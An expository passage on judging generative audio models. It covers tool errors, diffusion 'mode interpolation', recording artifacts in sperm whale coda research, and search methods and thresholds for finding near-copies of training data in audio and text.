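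Average errors can hide this sort of failure. Gu and colleagues report the root mean square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. An error of 80 cents could mean that the pitch is slightly off everywhere, or that it is perfect except in one of every 225 measurements, where the tracker jumps by an octave (1,200 cents), because 1,200/√225 = 80. An evaluator should look at individual errors, since a few octave jumps could create a set of apparently new pitch patterns.

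Automatic transcribers make errors of their own, which can be mistaken for damage done by a codec. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) measures that damage by running the same transcriber, Whisper, on the original and resynthesised speech and counting the characters that differ. If Whisper transcribes the original as "pit" and the resynthesised version as "spit", it has added one character to a three-character word, an error of 33%. This method needs no human transcript, and mistakes that Whisper makes on both versions don't count as differences.

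That cancellation is a weakness when the claim concerns new words. Transcribers learn from ordinary language, so they may write a familiar word for an unfamiliar sequence of sounds in both versions. They can also transcribe meaningless syllables as words, and *MUSEBENCH* reports that such syllables are common in generated singing. A trained phonetician or a tool that transcribes individual sounds is a better choice for claims about new words.

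Some tools cannot detect the artifact at all. Gu and colleagues used an automatic predictor of sound quality that works at a 16 kHz sampling rate, so it cannot measure anything above 8 kHz. On one set of singing recordings, DAC's resynthesised versions scored 4.33 out of 5, the same as the originals. Listeners, who heard the full frequency range, rated the resynthesised versions 85 out of 100 and the originals 89.

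The usual remedy is to repeat the measurement with a second tool. If two tools each err on 5% of clips and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25%. In practice the errors are rarely independent, because a faint whistle or a creaky voice can confuse two pitch trackers at once. It is better to pick tools that work on different principles and inspect the clips where they disagree.

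The evaluator can also test the tool on sounds with a known answer. Gu and colleagues tested their network components on simple synthetic waves because they could not reliably separate artifacts from the sound itself in real recordings. For VOT, one could lengthen the puff of air in a real recording by 10 milliseconds and see whether the measurement rises by the same amount.

### Outputs that fall between kinds of training data

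The artifacts described so far add something recognisable to a sound, but diffusion models can also produce clean, plausible outputs that belong to no category in the data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Some of its 100 million outputs fell in the gaps between neighbouring clusters, where the source distribution has practically no values. The team called this mode interpolation (a mode is one of the clusters). It became rarer with more training data and with wider gaps.

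This happens because networks learn smooth functions, while the optimal denoiser has to jump sharply from one cluster to the next once little noise is left. In the earlier example with training values of −1 and +1, standing for VOTs of 20 and 60 milliseconds, the optimal guess was tanh(x/σ²). For a sample at x = 0.05 and a noise level of σ = 0.1, that guess is tanh(5), or 0.9999, and the final step moves the sample to 60 milliseconds. If a network cannot learn a curve steeper than tanh(4x), its guess is 0.20, and the same sample ends at 44 milliseconds.

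Aithal and colleagues confirmed the cause by replacing the network's estimate with the exact function for their clusters, after which no outputs fell in the gaps. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) made the learned function smoother, either by penalising large network weights or by using less training data, and more outputs fell in the gaps. But smoothness is probably not the whole explanation for complex data. In a model of human hands, the correlation between errors in the learned function and malformed outputs had an R² of only 0.44.

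Whether an in-between output is valid depends on the source. Speakers often produce VOTs around 40 milliseconds, so an output of 44 could be a correct generalisation even though neither training value was close to it. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) studies the hypothesis that this same smoothing lets diffusion models create useful new outputs.

Other gaps in the training data exist because the missing examples would break a rule. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of its outputs contained the same shape twice. A model trained on photographs of hands produced some with six or more fingers. These images are not in the training set, but they do not count as generalisation because they break a rule that every training example follows. The outputs with two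 squares came from blending in the network's internal representation rather than from averaging two pictures, so averaging training examples would not reveal their origin.

Bhosale and colleagues build this distinction into their definitions. They first remove invalid outputs, then count a valid output as memorised if it lies within a set distance of a training example and as generalised otherwise. To apply the definitions strictly, they trained models on 190,000 pictures of chessboards and used a program to check whether each generated position was legal. A model that worked directly on pixels produced illegal positions 71% of the time, while one that worked on a compressed form of the image did so 12% of the time. An evaluator who checked only for copies would have counted most of these boards as successes.

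The last category can still include positions that don't show generalisation. The chess test counts only exact matches as memorised, so it classes a training position with one pawn moved as generalised. It can also class a legal position as generalised even if nothing like it occurs in real games.

When the data has no rule to check outputs against, Aithal and colleagues propose tracking the denoiser's guess during the final part of sampling. The guess settles early for normal outputs but keeps changing for in-between ones. On the shapes, discarding the samples with the most variable guesses removed 95% of the invalid samples and kept 95% of the valid ones. On hands, it removed 80% of the malformed images and kept 81% of the normal ones. There were 40 malformed and 88 normal hands, so about 17 of the 49 discarded images were normal. The check is useful for choosing which outputs to inspect,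 but it requires access to the sampling process.

Developers can also try to prevent these outputs by making the learned function sharper. Bhosale and colleagues did this during training and cut the pixel model's share of illegal boards from 71% to 56%. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) targets the regions between clusters. Too much sharpening risks copying, because the optimal denoiser has the sharpest possible function and reproduces the training set. In the chess experiment, at least, the share of legal new positions went up.

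Held-out recordings can show whether a gap in speech data is real. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 4% of a model's outputs have a VOT between 35 and 45 milliseconds, and that none of 3,000 held-out recordings do. The true rate in the source is very probably below 0.1%, and the outputs are likely to be interpolations. If 4% of the held-out recordings also fall in that range, the model has filled the gap correctly. The comparison is harder for a new sequence of sounds, such as a speech GAN might produce, because a language can allow a sequence that is absent from thousands of recordings.

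## Ruling out noise and distortion in the training recordings

The training objective does not distinguish speech or animal calls from recording noise such as hum, echoes and other voices. If most training clips contain a faint hum, a GAN's discriminator will learn to classify clips without it as fake, so the generator will learn to add it. Changing the decoder or the random seed will not remove the hum.

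Held-out recordings do not reveal the problem either. They usually come from the same rooms and microphones, so they contain the same hum.

### How recordings mislead

Background sound and overlapping voices are the simplest cases. If a second speaker is audible in some training clips, a model may add faint extra consonants to the words it generates.

Echoes are harder to recognise because they change the spectrum of the sound itself. Suppose a microphone picks up a sound directly and again τ seconds later, with the echo at a times the original amplitude. At frequency f, the echo multiplies the sound's power by

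1 + a² + 2a cos(2πfτ)

This creates ripples in the spectrum, with peaks at multiples of 1/τ. If the echo bounces off a table and travels 34 centimetres further than the direct sound, it arrives about 1 millisecond late and produces peaks at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 Hz. With a = 0.5, the peaks have nine times the power of the troughs. A formant tracker could report these peaks as resonances of the speaker's mouth, although moving the microphone would change their frequencies.

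Errors in preparing the data can have similar effects. If a clip starts 20 milliseconds after the release of a [p], a VOT of 60 milliseconds looks like one of 40. A model trained on such clips may produce intermediate values that no speaker used. If 2% of the clips labelled "pit" contain "spit", a model that learned the labels perfectly would produce "spit" for 2% of requests for "pit".

### Tracing a feature back to the recordings

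In a hypothetical example, 5% of a speech model's outputs contain a soft tap before [p]. The evaluator first searches the training recordings for the tap, including the quiet passages that aren't transcribed (noise during stop closures is a concern in TIMIT, the speech corpus used to train Beguš's English network). The evaluator finds the tap in 100 of 2,000 recordings.

The next step is to measure the level, duration and spectrum of the taps in the recordings and in the outputs. If both sets of taps last about 8 milliseconds, have most of their energy below 500 Hz and are equally loud relative to the speech, the model probably learned them from the recordings. If the generated taps are ten times as long, they probably did not come from the recordings.

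The evaluator then checks whether the tap is more common under certain recording conditions. Say the recordings come from ten sessions of 200 each, and 90 of the 100 taps come from one session. The rate is 45% in that session and 0.6% in the others, which suggests a problem with the equipment. But if only one person spoke in that session, the tap could also be a habit of that speaker. The evaluator could distinguish these explanations using recordings of the same person on another microphone.

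Retraining without the suspect session is a more direct test. If the tap came from there, the new model should produce it in about 6 of 1,000 outputs instead of 50. Training another model without 200 randomly chosen recordings would help show whether the smaller training set explains the drop. Noise-reduction software would keep all the recordings, but it can damage the speech and add distortions. The evaluator could also add the tap to a random 20% of clean recordings and check whether about 20% of the outputs contain it. A match would show that the model can learn such a noise, but not that it learned the original tap that way.

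Finally, the evaluator looks for the feature in recordings that other people made with different equipment, because a real property of speech should still appear there.

Matching recording conditions can leave very few clips to compare. *Music of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) compared sperm whale sounds generated by WhAM with natural ones. Only 12 of the 45 generated clips fell within the natural range on measures such as duration, noise and average frequency. Those 12 still differed from natural sounds according to all six audio-analysis networks, but only one difference was clear after correction for multiple comparisons. Sinha and Chavan could not tell whether the generator or the recording equipment caused the differences.

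### A GAN trained on sperm whale codas

Sperm whales communicate with codas, series of clicks that last less than two seconds. Biologists traditionally classify codas by the number and timing of their clicks. A "1+1+3" coda, for example, has two widely spaced clicks and then three in quick succession.

For *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026) trained a GAN on 2,209 codas recorded off Dominica. They used only the five most common of about 22 coda types, each with four or five clicks, and left out recordings in which other whales were too prominent.

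Their GAN has a third network besides the generator and discriminator. The generator receives 95 random numbers and a five-number code, and the third network predicts the code from the sound. Training penalises the generator when the prediction is wrong, so the generator learns to give each part of the code an audible effect. After training, the team raised one code number at a time from −1 to 12.5, far beyond the training range, and measured how the outputs changed across 2,500 sets of random numbers.

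One code number mainly controlled the number of clicks and their timing, which biologists already considered important. Two others affected the clicks' average frequency and how much that frequency varied within a coda, properties that researchers had not previously proposed as meaningful. The team took this as a clue that whales might use the spectrum of their clicks to communicate.

However, the third network can use any audible difference between training clips, including distance, depth or equipment, which can all change a click's spectrum. Noise can also skew the measurement, because the outputs became noisier at extreme code values. The team measured frequencies between 2 and 16 kHz, and noise spread evenly over that band has an average frequency of 9 kHz. If a click averages 6 kHz and noise makes up a fifth of the measured signal, the average rises to 6.6 kHz. Comparing the five code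 numbers controls for this only if they all add about the same amount of noise.

The team also trained a second model with a six-number code, and one of those numbers again controlled the number of clicks. The main text does not report repeating this check for the spectral properties, or retraining with noise removed or added. The raw recordings are not public, so outsiders cannot easily run these tests.

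Some background sound did get into the model. Beguš, Leban and Gero's 2023 preprint of the same paper shows a generated coda with faint extra peaks, which they attribute to other whales in the training recordings. This matters for the model's most striking outputs, which resembled a coda type with nine evenly spaced clicks, although no training coda had more than five. The model's longer codas were also more regular, as longer real codas are. They concluded that the model had inferred a hidden rule of the communication system.

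Overlapping codas from two whales could also explain the nine clicks, since a four-click coda and a five-click coda together contain nine. Two overlapping codas would rarely be evenly spaced, but the click detector in the preprint favoured even spacing when several readings were possible. The journal version reports that the conclusions do not depend on the detector's settings. Counting the faint clicks in the training clips and retraining the model without the affected clips would be a more direct test.

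The claims also became more cautious between the two versions. The 2023 abstract said the method suggested "that sperm whales encode information" through these properties. The 2026 abstract instead describes what the model encodes, and the team says it does not claim causation in whales.

### Vowel-like patterns in real codas

To follow up the clue, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, examined real recordings of 1,375 codas, containing 7,181 clicks, from whales that wore a recording tag. They cut out the silence between clicks, which made the spectrum of a whole coda easier to see.

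Some codas had one strong frequency peak below 10 kHz, at about 5,780 Hz on average. Others had two, at about 3,757 and 6,579 Hz. The team called the first kind a-codas and the second i-codas, by analogy with the formants of human vowels. In some codas the peaks rose or fell from click to click. The team compared these to diphthongs, vowels that change partway through.

In 78% of codas, every click was of the same type. If a third of all clicks were i-type and each click were independent, this would happen in only about 14% of five-click codas. The clicks in a coda clearly share something, but it need not be the whale's intention. It could be the whale's depth or orientation, which also change little within two seconds.

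The vowels tend to persist across codas as well. The paper transcribes a dialogue between a whale named Pinchy and an untagged whale. Of Pinchy's first 22 codas, 15 are i and 7 are a, and the vowel changes only four times. A random order would average between nine and ten changes. Runs like these could reflect the whale's choice, its mood or a slow change in its position.

Some of the methods may make the categories look tidier than they are. One author labelled the codas by hand, and the team then chose the software settings for each whale that best reproduced those labels. The agreement of 80% to 100% therefore overstates how well the software would label new codas.

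The team also excluded three whales that had few codas and no i-codas. One of them, Soursop, had 34 codas. If Soursop produced i-codas at the same rate as another whale, Sam (about 10%), 34 independent codas would include no i-codas about 3% of the time. The absence of i-codas could be due to chance, as the team suggests, but some whales may not produce the pattern, or their tags may not have captured it.

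The paper includes several controls for recording conditions:

| Possible cause | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the recorder | Analysed codas from the whale wearing the tag | Distance nearly constant |
| Heading | Correlation with peak frequency | r = 0.002 |
| Roll | Correlation with peak frequency | r = 0.01 |
| Tilt of the body up or down | Correlation with peak frequency | r = −0.26 |
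| Depth | Correlation with peak frequency | r = 0.59 |
| Position of the tag | Compared 17 codas recorded on two whales' tags | Almost identical spectra |

The result for depth is the least reassuring, because a correlation of 0.59 means that depth accounts for about 35% of the variation in peak frequency. Beguš and colleagues expected some effect, since the air sac that they think shapes the sound should shrink as a whale dives. They point out that both vowels occur at various depths, and that a whale named TBB produced a falling pattern and then a rising one during the same dive. These examples show that depth is not the only cause, but they are too few to show how often it determines the vowel. A better test would compare a-codas and i-codas that the same whale produced at the same depth within a few minutes.

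The near-zero correlation for roll is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if rolling left and right had the same effect on the sound, the correlation would be close to zero however large that effect was. The comparison of two tags comes from a single recording session.

### Ripples and orientation

Luke Rendell, a marine biologist at the University of St Andrews, thinks the team did not do enough to rule out recording artifacts. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* (2025), he argues that each sperm whale click consists of several pulses, which can create ripples in the spectrum that resemble the reported pattern.

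The paper partly addresses this objection. To classify individual clicks, the team measured only the first pulse, stopping 1.5 milliseconds after its peak, while the second pulse arrives after 3.1 milliseconds on average. The spacing of the peaks also counts against this version of the objection, because by the echo formula, pulses 3.1 milliseconds apart create peaks about 320 Hz apart, whereas the two peaks of an i-coda are about 2,800 Hz apart.

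An earlier echo could still produce the pattern. Peaks 2,800 Hz apart correspond to a delay of about 0.35 milliseconds, or roughly half a metre of extra travel in water. A reflection within the whale's head could plausibly have that delay, and measuring only the first pulse would not exclude it. Such a reflection would be part of the sound the whale makes, but the whale might not control it. The hand labels are also based on longer, 15-millisecond segments that include later pulses.

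The whale's orientation to the recorder can also distort a recording. For *Audiovisual diarization of overlapping click trains in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) vocal sparring*, Berkenbaum, Glotin and colleagues (2026) recorded two young males off Mauritius with three underwater microphones and two cameras, usually from 10 to 30 metres away. Echoes, the whales' bodies and changes in orientation altered the spectra of their clicks. Below the surface, delayed echoes could be mistaken for extra pulses. The team concluded that fluctuations below 5 kHz, where the lower peak of an i-coda falls, were probably mechanical rather than biological.

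Their warning does not directly undermine the vowel study, because they analysed long trains of clicks rather than codas and accept that tags on the whale avoid the distortion caused by sound travelling through water. But it does weaken one supporting argument. Beguš and colleagues infer that whales can probably hear the difference between the vowels because the tags also picked up both types from untagged whales nearby, and those recordings are exposed to the effects that Berkenbaum and colleagues describe.

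The recordings of untagged whales help rule out some faults in the tag. In the first part of Pinchy's dialogue, the two whales produced codas within a second of each other ten times, and in five of these pairs one coda was an a and the other an i. A passing noise or a fault in the electronics should have affected both codas. But the whales were at different distances and angles from the tag, so orientation remains a possible explanation for the other whale's vowels.

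### The phonology paper and other recordings

In April 2026 Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, reported that the vowels also follow patterns in timing:

- Some types of coda occur more often with one vowel than the other.
- A-codas generally last longer than i-codas.
- I-codas fall into a short group and a long group.
- The typical length of a coda differs between whales.
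- When the first or last click does not match its own coda, it often matches the neighbouring coda.

The first three findings are the best evidence against a pure recording artifact. An echo can change the spectrum of a click, but it has little effect on the time between clicks. If the spectrum and the timing are related, something about the whale or its situation probably affects both. The cause could be deliberate control, but it could also be depth or excitement.

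The last finding is weaker evidence. The team compares it to coarticulation in human speech, in which a sound takes on features of its neighbours. A slow change in recording conditions could produce the same result, because the clicks at the edge of a coda are closest in time to the neighbouring coda. Berkenbaum and colleagues warn that apparent coarticulation can be an artifact in recordings made away from the whale's body.

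The new paper is probably not an independent replication. According to National Geographic's *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'* (2026), the paper covers over 1,100 codas from 15 whales off Dominica, and part of the analysis focuses on Atwood, Fork, TBB and Pinchy. Those four whales also supplied 909 of the 1,121 codas that the earlier study labelled as a or i.

Beguš told Science News that his team had found the same pattern in recordings that other laboratories made with different equipment, but the work was unpublished at the time. Those findings would be more valuable than further analysis of the Dominica recordings, because a fault in one set of tags could not explain a pattern that also appears in recordings made with other equipment.

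Sinha and Chavan studied 1,952 codas from 63 public recordings, 30 of them from tags. They used pretrained networks to group codas that sounded alike, then tested whether standard spectral measurements could predict the groups in recordings they had set aside. These measurements improved accuracy by only 0.31 percentage points over variables related to the recordings. This shows how hard it is to separate spectral differences from recording differences. It does not refute the vowel study, because the groups were not the a and i vowels.

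Their study also had few independent sources, so they could divide the recordings into only four separate pools for testing. Even if all four gave results in the same direction, the exact test would give a p-value of 1/2⁴, or 0.0625, which misses the usual 5% threshold however many thousands of clicks the recordings contain.

### What the whales do and what it means

The dispute involves three separate questions: whether the pattern is in the data, whether the whales produce it deliberately, and whether it carries meaning.

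The pattern is almost certainly in the tag recordings. It is far too consistent within codas to be random, and its link with timing suggests that the equipment alone does not explain it. It is still unclear how much of it comes from depth or reflections.

The evidence for deliberate control is weaker. Beguš and colleagues calculate that lengthening the air sac from 2.2 to 2.7 centimetres would lower its resonance from about 7,800 to 6,350 Hz, so a small movement could be enough. But they acknowledge that such predictions about the whale's anatomy are hard to test at present. Stephanie King, a marine biologist at the University of Bristol, suggested to Science News that the pattern may reflect arousal, meaning how alert or relaxed the animal is. Shane Gero, a co-author, agreed that it might encode an emotional state. In that case the whales might not be producing the pattern deliberately.

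If whales matched each other's vowels more often than chance, this would be evidence that they control their vowels. In the ten pairs from the first part of Pinchy's dialogue, the vowels matched five times, the number expected by chance given the proportions of a and i. Ten pairs are too few to settle the question, and the paper leaves the structure of such exchanges to future work.

Nobody has shown that the vowels carry meaning, as the authors themselves say, and Rendell says there is no evidence that whales respond to them. Denise Herzing, who studies dolphin communication, objects to the word "vowel" because it suggests something like human language, though she thinks the pattern is worth exploring. Researchers could look for a link between the vowels and what the whales do next, or play back codas that differ only in the vowel and observe the response. Gero's team is collecting data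 on where the whales are and what they are doing when they produce each type.

A generative model can help with the first of the three questions. The GAN led researchers to examine click spectra, which most earlier coda research had neglected, and they then found a pattern in real codas. Retraining it on cleaner or independently recorded codas could also help separate the whales' sounds from recording noise. The model cannot show whether the whales control the pattern, because its training data contains sound but nothing about their muscles or intentions. It also cannot show that the pattern has meaning, because the training procedure requires the code in its outputs to be informative to the third network, whether or not whales use the same differences to communicate.

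## Searching the training set for near-copies

An output that passes the checks for artifacts and recording noise may still be a near-copy. TANGO's 45,000 training clips and an equal number of outputs form about two billion pairs. A computer therefore has to do most of the comparing, and people check only the closest pairs.

### The search procedure

A typical search has five steps:

1. Compute a descriptor for every output and every training example.
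2. Find each output's nearest neighbour in the training set.
3. Correct the similarity score, because some sounds resemble almost everything.
4. Flag the outputs whose score passes a threshold, ideally one set on pairs known not to match.
5. Listen to each flagged pair and decide whether the output is a near-copy.

Bralios and colleagues searched TANGO's training set in roughly this way. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to notice later. If the descriptor ranks the wrong training clip first, the listener hears two different sounds, rejects the pair, and never hears the real source.

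### What each descriptor responds to

Comparing raw waveforms rarely finds near-copies. A 500 Hz tone repeats every 2 milliseconds, so delaying it by 1 millisecond turns every peak into a trough. The delayed tone sounds the same, but its waveform is as far from the original as a tone of that loudness can be.

Bralios and colleagues instead used the same 1,712 numbers as in their search for duplicates. These numbers are a coarse mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in 16 frequency bands at 107 time steps of about 96 milliseconds each. Two clips score highly if their energy rises and falls in the same bands at the same times. If a copy starts half a second late, its numbers shift by about five steps and the score can drop sharply.

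They also tried CLAP, a neural network trained to match recordings with their captions. Its descriptor mostly captures what kind of sound a clip contains. For one output containing sneezes, searching with CLAP retrieved a training clip with a sneeze at the same moment as the output's first sneeze, while searching with the mel spectrogram retrieved a clip with a burp at that moment.

MERT is a similar general-purpose network that learned from music without captions. When Kim and colleagues used CLAP and MERT to search for copied instrument parts, both responded mainly to timbre, the quality that distinguishes a guitar from a piano playing the same note.

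When audio is represented as tokens, near-copies can be found with something closer to a text search. "Simple and Controllable Music Generation", which introduced the music generator MusicGen, counts a match when at least 80% of the coarsest tokens are identical at the same positions. "MusicLM: Generating Music From Text", which introduced another music generator, compares how often each token occurs and ignores the order. The first test requires almost identical sound with the same timing, while the second can confuse two pieces that use similar sounds in a different order.

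Some networks learn to recognise different performances of the same composition, such as cover versions. They respond to melody and harmony and largely ignore the instrument. Kim and colleagues used two such networks, their own musicDNA and a public model called CLEWS. Both compare 20-second windows taken every 5 seconds, so they can find a copied passage even if it appears at a different point in the piece.

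| Descriptor | What gives a high score | Near-copies it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | Energy in the same bands at the same times | Shifted, stretched or transposed copies |
| CLAP and MERT | The same kind of sound or instrument | The same melody on another instrument |
| Audio tokens at matching positions | Almost identical sound | Copies with small changes in sound or timing |
| Version recognition | The same melody and harmony | Sounds without a tune, such as a cough |

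The sequence of individual sounds in speech is the equivalent of a melody. An evaluator checking whether a model copied a word should compare these sequences. A descriptor designed to recognise speakers would find recordings of similar voices instead.

Similarity scores from different descriptors are not interchangeable. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* reports an average similarity of 0.69 with CLAP and 0.95 with MERT between one model's outputs and its training data. After the team steered the model away from its training data, the averages fell to 0.40 and 0.89. The MERT average was still higher than the original CLAP average, so a cutoff of 0.9 would mean something quite different for each descriptor.

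### Correcting the scores

For the same reason, a fixed cutoff can be unfair to different sounds under one descriptor. The correction that Bralios and colleagues applied when they looked for duplicates in AudioCaps also works for outputs:

corrected similarity = s(q, r) − 0.5 × b(q)

Here q is an output, r is a training clip, and b(q) is again the average similarity between q and the five background clips most like it.

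Suppose one output is steady rain and another is a dog bark followed by a slamming door:

| Output | Similarity to nearest training clip | Background average b(q) | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Bark and door | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

With their threshold of 0.5005, only the second output goes to a listener, although the rain had the higher raw score. The correction never changes which clip is nearest, because b(q) is the same for every training clip.

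The background set must not contain copies of training clips. If one of the five background clips for the bark were a duplicate of the bark's nearest training clip, its similarity would be 0.85 instead of 0.62, b(q) would rise to 0.67, and the corrected similarity would fall to 0.52. A second duplicate would lower the corrected similarity to 0.49, below the threshold.

Kim and colleagues corrected MERT differently, by subtracting the average descriptor of 1,471 random training segments from every descriptor. Two clips with the descriptors (10, 1) and (10, −1) show why this helps. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but almost all of it comes from the 10 that they share with every other clip. If the average descriptor is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1.

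### Setting the threshold

The best way to set a threshold is to search the training set with held-out recordings, as though they were outputs. None of them can be a copy, so their scores show how close a match can be by chance. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule, developed for language models. With N held-out examples and an acceptable false-positive rate α, the threshold is the K-th highest held-out score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. An output counts as a near-copy only if it scores strictly higher than the threshold.

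With 999 held-out recordings and α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score (K = 10). With only 20 recordings, K rounds down to zero, so no threshold can guarantee a false-positive rate of 1%. The guarantee also assumes that outputs without copying would score like the held-out recordings, so it no longer holds if the outputs are quieter or noisier than those recordings.

Even a valid threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100 of 10,000 original outputs as copies, so a person still has to check the flagged pairs.

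A threshold can also become too lenient as the training set grows, because a larger set offers more chances for a close match. Bralios and colleagues chose theirs from the scores of the model trained on 1,000 clips, most of whose outputs were copies, and then applied it to models trained on 5,000 and 45,000. If an unrelated pair passed the threshold once in a million comparisons, about 0.1% of outputs would be flagged by chance with 1,000 training clips and 4.4% with 45,000. The held-out search should therefore use the full training set.

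Held-out examples sometimes turn out to be in the training set. Cooper and colleagues point out that this can only raise the threshold, which makes claims of copying more cautious. But a higher threshold also hides copies, which is a problem if an evaluator wants to show that a model rarely copies.

### The distance ratio

Studies of image models often use a different rule, which compares an output's two nearest training examples. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) defines the ratio as

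r(x) = ‖x − x₍₁₎‖ / ‖x − x₍₂₎‖

where x₍₁₎ and x₍₂₎ are the nearest and second-nearest training examples to the output x. The output counts as memorised if r(x) is below 1/3. If its nearest neighbour is at a distance of 2 and the next at 9, the ratio is 0.22 and the output counts as memorised. If the distances are 6 and 9, the ratio is 0.67 and it does not.

If an output's ratio is below the 1/3 cutoff, its distance to the nearest training example must be less than half the distance between that example and the second-nearest one. The rule therefore adapts to how crowded the training data is, without a separate background set.

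Dividing an output's distance to its nearest training example by its distance to the second nearest fails to detect copying when the training set contains duplicates. If the nearest example appears twice, at a distance of 2, the ratio is 1 and the output looks original. The ratio is still 1 if both duplicates are at a distance of 0.01. If the output is an exact copy, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Near-duplicates cause almost the same problem, since distances of 2 and 2.1 give a ratio of 0.95.

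This is a serious weakness because duplicates in the training set are a common source of copies. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) note in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* that the training examples diffusion models memorise are typically either far from all others or repeated in the dataset. The ratio is good at finding copies of isolated examples but can miss copies of repeated ones.

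To keep duplicates in the training set from hiding a copy, an evaluator can treat each group of duplicates as one example and measure the second distance to the nearest example outside the group. Another option, which Gegenfurtner and colleagues mention, is to divide the nearest distance by the average distance to the K nearest examples. With K = 5 and distances of 0.5, 0.5, 9, 9 and 9, the average is 5.6 and the ratio is 0.09, so the copy stands out again. But if the training set contains five duplicates, the average is 0.5 and the ratio returns to 1.

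Cutoffs from different papers also may not be directly comparable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues use squared distances, so a cutoff of 1/3 in their formula would correspond to 0.58 in the formula above.

The 1/3 threshold does not suit all data either. With thousands of pixels, unrelated images tend to be about equally far apart, so the ratio for a new image is usually well above 1/3. The ratio is often lower when each example is a single number. In the earlier example with training VOTs of 20 and 60 milliseconds, the rule would flag every output from 20 to 30 or from 50 to 60. If real speakers' values were spread evenly between 20 and 60, it would classify half of all new recordings as memorised.

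Held-out data reveals this kind of error. Merger and Goldt (2026) computed the ratio for both test and generated images in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, using models trained on small photographs. They found that the models were more likely to copy isolated training images, those with few similar images around them. This result would be hard to interpret without the test images, because any picture close to an isolated image is far from its second-nearest neighbour, which lowers the ratio even for a new photograph.

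An evaluator should report how many different training examples a model copies, as well as the percentage of its outputs that are memorised. If 50 of 1,000 outputs fall below the cutoff, the model may have copied 50 examples once each or one example 50 times. These two cases have different causes and remedies.

### Exact search in text

Text is easier to search in one respect, because two words are either identical or not. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues measured the share of n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) in generated text that do not occur in the training data. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) describes this as an early measure in a line of work that still relies mostly on overlapping text.

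The measured novelty depends on n, the number of words in each sequence compared. Suppose a model writes "the cat sat on the mat" and the closest training sentence is "the dog sat on the mat". With n = 3, two of the four sequences, "the cat sat" and "cat sat on", are new, so the novelty is 50%. With n = 6, the only sequence is the whole sentence, which is new, so the novelty is 100%.

Searches of this kind now cover entire training sets. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds exact matches in 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It uses a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The longest match for any piece of output is next to where that piece would fit in the list, so a single lookup finds it. The system then keeps the matches made of the rarest combinations of words, since common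 phrases appear in many documents. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the output.

Exact matches need a baseline too, because some text is predictable. Cooper and colleagues gave the language model OLMo 2 the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 written after its training ended. They then checked whether it continued each passage exactly:

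| Length of the continuation | Exact matches, training passages | Baseline from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Predictability could therefore explain about a quarter of the 10-token matches. The 50-token matches are rarer but much better evidence of copying, particularly since their 0.04% baseline comes from a single passage that turned out not to be new to the model.

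The same precaution applies to text that a model writes without such a prompt. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) indexed the 13-token sequences in two million training documents. About 2.7% of the sequences in held-out documents were in the index, because people reuse quotations and standard phrases. In text written by a conventional language model trained on the same data, the figure was 0.42%. This is less overlap than in real new text, so the 0.42% alone is not evidence of copying. An average this low could still include a few long copied passages, so the longest matches need a separate check.

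A copy can also consist of many short pieces. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' answers to ordinary requests with text on the web, using human answers to the same requests as a baseline. In the most extreme cases, almost all of an answer matched existing text, often in snippets from several sources. A search for a single source would understate this kind of copying. In audio, a descriptor of a whole clip would also understate copying in short pieces.

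Exact search can miss copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. Longer fragments broke into short matches that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. A method that compared sets of small fingerprints did better.

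Allowing a few differences helps find near-copies, but the limit is partly arbitrary. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), some clearly memorised passages exceeded the limit of five edits because of punctuation and formatting. A few outputs also matched a different part of the book from the one the researchers expected, so comparing an output only with its presumed source would miss such copies.

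Generated code can copy what a training example does even when its text differs. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) runs the generated code to check whether it behaves like the training example, which finds cases that comparing the text misses. Text comparisons also need a baseline. In the same paper, 1.6% of one model's completions were near-verbatim matches, but so were 1.2% of the reference model's.

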